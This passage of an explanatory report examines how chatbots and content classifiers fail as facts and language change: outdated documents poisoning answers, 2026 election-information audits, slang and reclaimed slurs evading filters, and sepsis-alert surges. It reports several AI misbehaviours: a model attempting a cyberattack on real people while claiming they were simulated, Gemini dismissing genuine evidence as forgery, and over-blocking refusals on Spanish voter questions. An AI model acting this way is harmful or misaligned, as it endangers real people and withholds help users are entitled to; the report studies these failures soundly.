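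In ISD's tests, models could search the web for every question, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched. Only a third of these unsourced answers to ordinary voter questions were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The questions themselves may partly explain these low rates, because models may skip the search more often on some kinds of question.

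### Searches that return old pages

Chatbots do well when they run a search and fresh reports are plentiful. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them over 14 days in February 2026 with 2,100 questions based on that day's reports from six BBC regional services. The best systems chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, even though the events were only hours old. The multiple-choice format gives them some help, since the right answer is among the options and they can't respond by denying the premise. The BBC also publishes clear, dated articles, whereas a change in a state's voting rules may appear on one official page when dozens of older pages still give the previous rule.

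Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how much harm an old page can do. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For each one they asked a model for the current answer, first without help and then with a genuine but outdated document. Their measure counts only the damage done by the document:

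poisoning rate = (answers right without the document and wrong with it) / (answers right without the document).

With no instruction to trust the document, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model, both open models. It rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers told the models to follow the document. Up-to-date documents worked as intended in 97–100% of trials, so the models could use a document but often failed to notice that it had expired. Better knowledge gave little protection. In a stress test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, then got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document for each.

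Giving a model only the current date did little to correct its outdated answers. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the question and document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the old rule was still valid in one version and had expired in the other. Most answers stayed the same. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the expiry date and in all 50 when a table did.

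Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking documents by age as well as relevance before passing them to the model. This reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. An explicit end date had a larger effect, which suggests that election offices and others who publish rules could help with little effort by writing on the old page when the rule expired and what replaced it. ISD similarly advises election officials to look for stale pages and outdated PDFs on their own websites.

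These rates do not apply directly to chatbots in use, because each model received a single document, while a real search usually returns several, some of which may be current. The experiment shows what can happen if all the results are old, or if the model relies on an old one.

### Evidence that the model does not believe

A model may also reject correct, current evidence. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18 (2025), it kept answering that the year was 2024, because its training data went no further. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches from 2025. According to *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (The Hans India, 2025), he said the model responded that he had generated this material with AI and described the "dead giveaways".

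Karpathy had forgotten to turn on Gemini's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model found the correct year. Its earlier suspicion is useful in other circumstances, because forged screenshots are common and a model that trusted all of them would be easy to fool. In this conversation, though, Gemini treated each new piece of genuine evidence as another forgery, so Karpathy could not correct the error by showing it more evidence.

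Gemini accepted the results of its own search, so the episode shows distrust of a user's evidence, not of pages the model finds itself. There is less evidence of distrust toward those pages. In the forum discussion *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, people describe Gemini treating the real present as hypothetical or as a test. One commenter wonders whether this is a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the model might also distrust search results, since web pages are a natural place to hide such instructions.

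A model that mistakes reality for a test can do something worse than give a wrong answer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how an Anthropic model attempted a cyberattack on real people in July 2026 while incorrectly stating that they were simulated.

Fake-news detectors can make a similar mistake. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a language model that labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury, in which a steel reinforcing bar impaled someone, as "highly improbable". The system correctly rejected a video claiming that an asteroid had struck the Moon, partly because no credible outlet had reported it. Much of the news is improbable, so a detector that relies on improbability will tend to fail on the most surprising true stories. A lack of reports is much better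 evidence that an event did not happen, as long as the detector has checked recent news.

### Grok's ballot deadlines

Some false answers about new events involve no failed safeguard. Within hours of Joe Biden withdrawing from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, gave the false answer that the deadline for putting a new candidate on the ballot had already passed in nine states. The Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and four colleagues wrote to Musk on 5 August that the deadline had not passed in any of the nine. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but other people copied the answer into posts that reached millions. Grok kept giving the false answer until X corrected it on 31 July.

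Biden's withdrawal on 21 July did not change the ballot deadlines. Grok might have given the same wrong answer before then, but few people had reason to ask whether a party could still replace its presidential candidate. The withdrawal made that question urgent, so the error mattered more. This was a distribution shift in which users' questions changed but the correct answers did not.

The five officials asked X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a website run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, noting that OpenAI had already programmed ChatGPT to do so. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that X then had Grok begin its answers to such questions with a link to Vote.gov. There is no sign that Grok had such a referral in July. It did have a disclaimer that users should verify its answers, and nothing suggests it failed to appear.

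So this was a plain error rather than a failed safeguard, because the referral came later. A wrong answer is evidence of a failed safeguard only if a referral, search or refusal was supposed to prevent it. Chatbots also made such errors about rules that had been in force for years. In early 2024, testers asked five chatbots about voter registration in Nevada, and four wrongly said it closed weeks before Election Day. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* points out that Nevada had allowed same-day registration since 2019.

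### Three audits before the 2026 midterm elections

ISD's study was one of several that tested how well chatbots answered voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an organisation founded by Page Gardner, ran another. Gardner announced its results a week before the vote in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice for its *AI and Elections* (2026).

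| Audit | When | What it tested | Main result for English or overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | June 2026 | Six models, ten states, 900 answers in English and 900 in Spanish to ordinary questions | 29% flawed, including 6% outdated |
| Gardner (IFPG) | October 2026 sample | Seven products, 63 close races | 13.9% of answers on how to vote outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
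| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google, three states, 402 answers | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers |

The results differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. ISD's 29% includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, and these made up more than half of the total. A study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's questions covered political news in general, and its result doesn't show whether a safeguard should have stopped the errors.

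ISD researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten states and put them to six models in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Seven analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources. In English, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of these questions accurately and completely and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Across all models, the rate was lower in Spanish (55%) than in English (71%), mostly because the Spanish answers left out more.

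Some answers were clearly out of date. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave dates from the 2024 election 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the first mistake nine times and the second three times.

The study offers no direct comparison between rules that had recently changed and rules that had not, but the worst questions provide a clue. Four questions drew outdated or inaccurate replies in at least seven of 12 cases, and three of the four concerned a recent change:

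- In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope can't by itself invalidate a mail ballot. Every model gave the old rule in at least one language.
- In Arizona, voters had five calendar days after the election to resolve a problem with their signature. All the models except Gemini gave the earlier limit of five business days.
- In Minnesota, any adult US citizen had been able to witness an absentee ballot since a change in the law in 2024. Models often still required a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

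The fourth question was about Ohio voters who had missed the deadline for changing their address. It was difficult because the rule was complicated, and the models oversimplified it.

ISD chose its states partly because they had changed their rules, so changes were likely to be common among the easy questions too. Measuring the effect of a change would require comparing changed and unchanged rules of similar complexity. The knowledge cutoff also can't explain all three cases. Sonnet 4.6 had a reliable cutoff of August 2025, after Minnesota changed its law in 2024 and after Arizona's shorter deadline began to apply with that year's elections. As with the helplines, older pages may have outnumbered newer ones in the training data and in search results. ISD suspects that current information on Arizona was hard to find, because all the models did rather poorly on questions about that state.

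The study is a weak test of referrals. ISD reached five of the six models through the API, which doesn't necessarily include the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the companies' own apps. For example, a voter using the Claude app might have seen a banner that the researchers didn't see. ISD also asked each question only once per model and language. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so small differences between models mean little.

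The IFPG audit was much larger, with 151,872 answers by late October. The consulting firm Dewey Digital took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what people ask. The figures for factual errors come from a sample of the October answers, and Gardner doesn't give the sample's size.

Error rates varied more between products than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The elections and changes in the law were the same for all three, so the changes alone can't account for the errors. It's unclear from the announcement whether the researchers used the apps or the API. If they used the API for some products, the absence of the apps' safeguards could explain part of the gap.

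The products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. IFPG's figures combine refusals with other failures, so they do not show how many answers a safeguard withheld. If a safeguard caused the refusals, it was over-blocking, and this affected Spanish speakers more. In 2024, by contrast, Copilot refused questions about the European election far more often in English than in Greek.

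**States United.** In September and October 2025, researchers found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. They found none in a second round a few months later. This is a real improvement, although the second round covered three states instead of six.

Part of Google's result also comes from a change in the format of its answers. From about 2 February 2026, many election searches returned only a list of links, with no written summary that could contain a false claim. All 79 answers collected through a test account with a history of election-sceptical browsing had this form, so at most 323 answers had any text to check. Even if 323 independent answers contained no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 1%.

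After Google changed the format of its summaries, the share that mentioned a state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* cites the change as a prime example of how often companies alter their AI products.

ChatGPT's answers were accurate but often incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. Across both products, answers to this question were incomplete 100% of the time for Arizona, 77.8% for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still filing. States United concludes that systems that look up information only periodically will always be behind on who is running. But long lists are also harder to reproduce than short ones, so new filings may explain only part of the difference between the states.

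States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state's election website in 39.4% of its answers. It is unclear how many of the other answers count as safeguard failures. OpenAI had set up a referral to CanIVote.org in 2024, but States United counted mentions of state websites, so its figures don't show whether that referral still worked.

ChatGPT was most likely to send people to an official source when they asked about their nearest polling place. It mentioned the state's website in 88.2% of those answers and in 33.6% of its answers to other questions. It can't name a polling place without the user's address, so it has little choice but to refer the user elsewhere. For a registration deadline, it can produce a plausible answer from memory, and a voter who gets last year's deadline without a link has no easy way to discover the mistake.

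## New words and words that change meaning

Voters ask about registration deadlines in much the same words as they did ten years ago, but insults, drug slang and teenagers' jokes change far more quickly. A classifier trained on older messages can therefore fail on new wording, even if the harm is familiar.

| Change | Example | Form of shift | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word appears for an old harm | New slang for a drug | Covariate shift | Miss |
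| A harmless word gains a harmful sense | "Gammon", a kind of ham, becomes a political insult | Concept drift | Miss at first, over-blocking if someone then bans the word |
| A slur becomes harmless when members of the insulted group use it | A community reclaims the word as a sign of pride or friendship | Concept drift | Over-blocking |

The type of shift also depends on the safeguard's input. For a word list, the input x is a single word, so the change in the meaning of "gammon" is concept drift. A classifier that reads whole messages may face only covariate shift, because sentences calling a politician a gammon were rare when the word just meant ham, but would have been insults even then. This classifier might recognise the insult from the rest of the sentence.

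With reclaimed slurs, the text often leaves out the deciding fact, which is who wrote it. If g stands for the writer's group, then

P(y = 1 | x) = Σ_g P(y = 1 | x, g) P(g | x).

The probability that a message containing the word is abusive can therefore fall in two ways. Members of the group may start using the word without malice, or they may come to write a larger share of the messages that contain it. A classifier whose only input is x can't distinguish a friendly message from a hostile one with the same wording.

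### Classifiers tested on later posts

Researchers can measure how quickly a classifier becomes outdated by training it on older posts and testing it on newer ones. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, with five collections of social media posts in four languages. They split each collection twice, once at random and once by date. The split by date used the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. Both splits kept the share of abusive posts constant, so prior probability shift can't explain the results.

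Their main score, F1, combines precision with recall, the share of harmful messages that a classifier catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They calculated F1 separately for abusive and harmless posts and averaged the two scores. The table shows this average, on a scale of 0 to 100, for small language models they trained on each collection.

| Collection | Period covered | Random division | Division by date | Loss |
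|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, racism and sexism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

Longer periods generally brought larger losses, but the Chinese classifier lost almost nothing over eight years. Jin and colleagues suggest that its data had less scope to change because it was limited to sexism and so covered fewer topics. Some of the loss in the other classifiers may not come from ageing, because a random split can put posts from the same argument into both the training and test sets, which makes a classifier look better than it is.

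Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a general model with 30 billion parameters, on the English test posts without training it on either collection. On the 33-month collection, it scored 64.3 with the random division and 71.5 on the newest posts, so the newest posts were no harder for a model that had not learned from the older ones. OpenAssistant also beat the small classifier on the newest posts, although it trailed it by 19 points on the random division.

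### A wider test of 20 models

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that may be several years old. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a good score on such a benchmark predicts how well a model handles changing language. It tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity.

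The first experiment tested models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each year separately. Most models were worse at identifying hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. Its training data ran to October 2023, so all the posts predate its knowledge cutoff.

Much of this decline came from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the sample, not from new language. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 but only 29% in 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, precision falls, which lowers F1 even if error rates stay the same. This alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.76 to about 0.63. It would have lowered the score of mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate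 the decline, from 0.50 to its actual final score of 0.38. It explains only about half of FLAN-T5-xl's fall from 0.75 to 0.56. The experiment thus shows some ageing, but less than the scores suggest.

The second experiment avoids this problem by using paired prompts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences in which one version contains a recent word, such as "doomscrolling", and the other an older word with the same meaning. They labelled the sentences as hateful or not and counted how often a model's classification changed when only that word changed. This happened in more than 10% of pairs for six of the 20 models, in 9.4% for GPT-4o and in 2.9% for Perspective API. Most of the new words were not insults, so the test measures how easily unfamiliar wording changes a model's classification, not whether the model detects new forms of hate.

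Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the models on four ordinary hate speech benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from their own two experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All eight 90% confidence intervals included zero, so the data don't establish that models with better benchmark scores do worse on changing language. But with correlations this low, a company has little reason to choose a classifier for next year's messages by its rank on an old benchmark.

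### Slang that parents and moderators do not know

People who check a classifier's decisions can also fall behind changes in language. For *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, children born from about 2010. They then tested whether 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models could explain what an expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms, and whether it could be harmful.

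| Group or model | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The phrase "let him cook" shows why harm was the hardest part. Players use it both to encourage someone who is doing well and to mock someone who is about to lose, and only the surrounding conversation shows which they mean.

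The test's design partly explains the children's lead. According to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, recruited 24 of her friends to create the list of expressions. The researchers also marked the models' answers against interpretations that children had approved. The children's high scores may therefore reflect agreement within one group of friends as well as knowledge of a generation's slang. The models tested are now old, and the prompts asked about isolated expressions, whereas a deployed classifier would usually see the whole message.

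The moderators' result matters even if newer models do much better, because staff who read a random sample of messages can find the harmful ones a classifier missed only if they understand them. If they recognise 38% of harmful expressions, as these moderators did, they will label many of the missed messages as harmless. The company will then underestimate its miss rate and may retrain its classifier on the wrong labels.

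### Looking up a new word

A model can search the web for a word it doesn't know. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Terms, New Toxicity* with Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired an insulting or otherwise harmful meaning. For example, people call someone an "Android" to mean they are low-class, in contrast to owners of Apple phones.

They first had to decide when a new meaning counts as established. A joke among five friends shouldn't make a common word suspect for everyone, so they relied on public consensus, which they tested in three steps:

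1. They collected candidate terms from online slang dictionaries, earlier research and heated discussions on the social network Weibo.
2. They searched Google for each term and had a language model read the top nine results. If these showed a harmful use, the term counted as toxic.
3. People checked the terms in two rounds and discussed disputed cases.

The resulting list had 974 terms. Cui and colleagues tested 490 sentences in which such terms were toxic and 134 in which new expressions were harmless. Five commercial moderation services caught between 0% and 26% of the toxic sentences. Baidu's service caught none, but it also caught no ordinary hate speech in a separate test, so its failure had little to do with new words. Tencent's service is a fairer example because it caught ordinary hate speech but only 17% of the toxic sentences with these terms.

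Language models did much better without any search. GPT-4o caught 56% and Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash caught 92%. Cui and colleagues then used other terms from the list to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up suspicious terms. They also trained a version that couldn't search. The table shows the share of toxic sentences each version caught, split by whether the original model already knew the term.

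| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | All toxic sentences | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Trained, no search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Trained, with search | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training. Search added only one point for known terms but nine for unknown ones, which are the terms that matter after the language changes. Search also improved the model's explanations. Without it, the model correctly flagged a pun on "mentally ill" but explained it as an insult to emotionally distant people. With search, the model wrongly flagged only about 2 of the 134 harmless sentences, so it had not learned to flag every unusual expression.

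The consensus method has a delay because a term enters the list only after web pages explaining its harmful meaning reach the first page of results. The test therefore included only terms that a search could explain. It can't show how the model would handle a newly coined word, which may have no such page.

### Guessing the meaning from context

When a search finds nothing, a model can still use the rest of the message. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) examines how well four models do this. The researchers wanted to find posts for public health research on overdoses, so a miss in their study is a relevant post that the model overlooked.

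The researchers began with existing words that have several meanings. In a sample of tweets from September 2022, 5,895 contained the word "smack", but only 28 concerned opioids. Any list containing the word would flag all 5,895 and be wrong about more than 99% of them. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and flagged only five other tweets, all of which the human labeller had been unsure about.

Carpenter and colleagues imitated slang that no model could have learned by replacing the ambiguous drug slang in 160 tweets, 80 about opioids and 80 about other things, with names of Pokémon characters. The models had classified 90–100% of the original tweets correctly. After the change, they caught 58.7% of the opioid tweets on average, and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught 10%.

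Once the key word was gone, the models missed about two in five opioid tweets, but they still did far better than the list. The test may be too hard because the models had already learned the Pokémon names and may have classified some tweets as being about the game. It is also easier than real traffic because half of the tweets were about opioids. If only one message in a thousand were, the same error rates would make only about 5% of flags correct. That estimate depends on a false-alarm rate of roughly 1%, which was measured on only 80 harmless tweets.

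Carpenter and colleagues also found a mistake in their own labels. All four models flagged a tweet that the human labeller had marked as unrelated to opioids. When the researchers reread the tweet, they saw that it named a former maker of codeine cough syrup and was probably about opioids after all.

### Reclaimed slurs

Context helps less when the missing fact is the writer's identity. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, four moderation models, and Perspective API on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the affected community had judged whether its use was friendly or hostile.

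No system agreed reliably with the community. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and hostile use. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

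Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64, after Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language did not violate the policy. The sentence lowered the model's scores by an average of 0.13 for posts with reclaimed language and 0.06 for hostile posts. A company that made the same change would block fewer friendly messages but let more abuse through.

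The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The community members assumed that the writer belonged to their group, while the models had to infer this from the text. WildGuard was also built to judge requests to a chatbot, not free-standing posts. Since the audit covers a single point in time, it can't show that these safeguards once worked and then became outdated. A system that flags every use of a slur may have over-blocked reclaimed uses from its first day.

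### Large models and small classifiers

Most of these experiments favour large general models over small fixed classifiers. Large models recognise more words and can use the rest of a message to interpret one they don't recognise. Cui and colleagues found that newer models generally caught more toxic terms, but these models were usually also more capable, so it's unclear how much their more recent training data contributed.

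Large general models do not always do better than models built for moderation. Perspective API handled the sentence pairs in *Hatevolution* better than GPT-4o did, with fewer changed verdicts and a higher F1. In the audit of reclaimed slurs, general models had no consistent advantage. A large model is also frozen after release, so its miss rate will rise as new words come into use. Its accuracy probably declines more slowly than a small classifier's, but none of these studies measured this by following one model in service for years.

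Running a large commercial model on every message can be too expensive, as Carpenter and colleagues note. To save money, companies commonly send the model only messages that contain a listed word. If the list passes on a share a of the harmful messages and the model catches a share b of those, the whole system catches a share ab of the harmful messages. If the Drug Enforcement Administration's list had selected the messages, even a perfect model would have caught at most 10% of the tweets with invented slang. The same calculation applies if a small classifier selects the messages instead of a word list.

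Nearly all of these tests used social media posts. People may write differently to a chatbot, and IBM's self-harm classifier is one case where results from Reddit carried over badly to chatbot logs. The systems' ranking may carry over better than their exact rates.

### Words from the news and words coined to avoid a filter

Cui and colleagues list public events among the four main sources of new Chinese terms. For example, the televised Spring Festival gala of February 2024 gave rise to a mocking expression for people who scheme against their own group. The original Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ended in October 2023, made up a meaning for the expression and misjudged a sentence containing it. The version with search found the real meaning and flagged the sentence. The gala is a convincing cause of the error because it took place after the training data ended, although this was a laboratory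 test and not a product in use.

Events can also lead people to use an ordinary word for abuse. Jin and colleagues mention a doctored video from 2020 that appeared to show the Al Jazeera journalist Ghada Oueiss naked in a jacuzzi. Hateful messages about the supposed incident followed, though few people would have associated jacuzzis with abuse. It is unknown whether any platform's filter missed the messages.

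A better documented case from a live platform involves a false alarm. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, and prosecutors accused Luigi Mangione of the murder. The Verge's *A Reddit moderation tool is flagging ‘Luigi’ as potentially violent content* reports that three months later Reddit's automatic moderation tool flagged a post about the video game *Luigi's Mansion 3* with a note to "check for violence". Reddit denied having a sitewide filter for the name. It said extra keyword checks had switched on because the forum was down to one moderator, who could still approve the post. The moderator said that Reddit, not the forum's own team, had put "Luigi" on the keyword list.

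If so, the safeguard apparently failed because someone had updated the list too broadly in response to the news, not because nobody had updated it. The name was now linked to violence in some messages but kept its old meaning in messages about Nintendo games, and a keyword filter can't distinguish the two uses. The failure also didn't stay silent for long, because the tool sent its mistake directly to a moderator.

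People coin other words to get past a filter. For example, they write "unalive" in place of words about death and killing, which some platforms are said to penalise. Dash (2026) says in *We are going to kill “unalive”* that the penalty may exist only in users' minds, because nobody wants to test it by using the ordinary words. Someone who writes "unalive" may therefore be grieving or reporting the news, with nothing harmful to hide.

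Other coded terms do carry hatred. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) describes how antisemitic vocabulary moves from extremist forums into mainstream discussion. Insiders still understand the original meaning, but the terms look harmless to everyone else, so the writer can deny intending it. Benzoni argues that this process produces new terms faster than blocklists can catch them.

When a new term spreads with the news, adding it to a list may fix the safeguard for as long as people use the term. But people who coined a term to avoid the list have a reason to coin another once it is added.

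In data, though, both kinds appear as a sudden increase in an unfamiliar word, and the writer's motive is rarely clear from the text. One word can also belong to both kinds, if some people invent it to avoid a filter and others then pick it up from friends. In the Luigi case, the two mixed within months. A forum about Mangione banned calls for violence, but it also required members to use his initials to avoid breaking Reddit's rules. *Why Reddit users are prefacing memes featuring Nintendo's Luigi with 'Nothing Violent'* (Johnson, Sivertson and colleagues, 2025) describes users who did this because they suspected Reddit of hiding posts. A researcher who collected these posts would find new wording after a killing, but some of it was a reaction to moderation, real or imagined.

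Counts of the older word can help show whether a new word is spreading because people are avoiding a filter or because of a news event. If they are avoiding a filter, the old word should become rarer as the new one spreads, while the total number of messages on the subject stays about the same. A news event should increase the total. It also helps to check whether the new word spreads on platforms that don't filter the old one. Neither comparison works well if a platform tightens its filter in the same week as the event, which is when it has the most reason to do so.

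## Sudden changes in what people send

A platform that tightens its filter in the week of a news event is often responding to a surge of messages on one subject. Even if most of these messages use ordinary words and describe things covered in the classifier's training data, the classifier can fail, because its overall error rate depends on how many messages of each kind it receives.

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 harmless messages a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000. Then terrorists attack a city, and the next day 50,000 of the million messages discuss the attack. All the messages are still harmless, but the classifier flags 20% of those about the attack because they mention bombs and bodies. These produce 10,000 false flags and the other 950,000 messages produce 9,500, so the total rises to 19,500.

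The overall false-alarm rate f is an average of the rates for the two kinds of message, weighted by their shares:

f = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

This is covariate shift, and the classifier already had the weakness before the attack. If 500 people a day wrote about attacks then, they accounted for only 100 of the 10,000 false flags, so a test on ordinary traffic would hardly have shown the problem. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the false flags are distributed. After the attack, one in five people who write about it gets a false flag, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else.

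### How precision depends on prevalence

The share of all messages that are harmful is called the prevalence, π. Let m be the miss rate. Out of N messages, πN are harmful and the classifier catches (1 − m)πN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N harmless ones. Precision is the number caught divided by the number flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

The formula is easier to use as a ratio of correct flags to false ones:

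correct flags / false flags = π / (1 − π) × (1 − m) / f.

Hospitals use similar classifiers to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and have published the numbers the formula needs. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of these and 12.4% of the others, so the second factor is 62 / 12.4 = 5. There were about 29 stays without sepsis for each one with it, so the model gave about six false alerts for every correct one. If only 1% of stays had involved sepsis, the same error rates would have produced about 20 false alerts for every correct one.

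In the attack example, prevalence hardly matters because only f has changed. If 1,000 harmful messages arrive each day both before and after the attack, and the classifier catches 900 of them, precision falls from 8.3% to 4.4% and total flags rise by 87%, from 10,900 to 20,400. In the earlier flags-and-misses example, a real wave of harmful messages raised flags by only 18%. An operator who judges danger by the number of flags would react far more strongly to the attack, which added no harmful messages, than to the real wave.

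### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

The best measurements of such a sudden change come from a different kind of safety system, used in hospitals in 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the software company Epic Systems, scores patients and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They used the same threshold throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

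| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Their absence would have raised the share of patients with an alert, but it doesn't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, well below the actual share of 21%.

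The change appears to have happened in two stages. In the first week after the first case, patients left but the number of alerts barely changed. Between the second week and the fifth, the number of patients was almost stable while alerts rose by 44%. This increase must have come mainly from a change in the patients, who were now sicker or more likely to set off a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data can't distinguish between these two possibilities. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not have suited patients with a virus.

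The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, but they give no figures. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both this letter and the later publication with Wong, which is more cautious about whether the alerts were wrong.

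If Finlayson and colleagues are right, COVID-19 made a fever weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis, and then 100 COVID-19 patients arrive with a fever but no bacterial sepsis. The probability of sepsis given a fever falls from 20% to 10%, because the 20 cases are now among 200 patients. This changes the relation between input and label for a model that receives data on fever but not the COVID-19 test result. With the test result as well, the model could distinguish many of the COVID-19 patients from the others.

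Nurses noticed this failure because every unnecessary alert interrupted one of them, and the hospital had a committee with the authority to turn the model off. Turning off the alerts also removed the warning for patients with bacterial sepsis. But when a chatbot blocks a harmless message, the person who sent it sees only that one refusal and can't tell whether the same thing is happening to thousands of others.

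An event can have this effect without making anyone ill. Finlayson and colleagues also mention that when a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may get tested. A model trained on patients who felt ill is then used on many who came because of the news.

### Meta's thresholds after 7 October 2023

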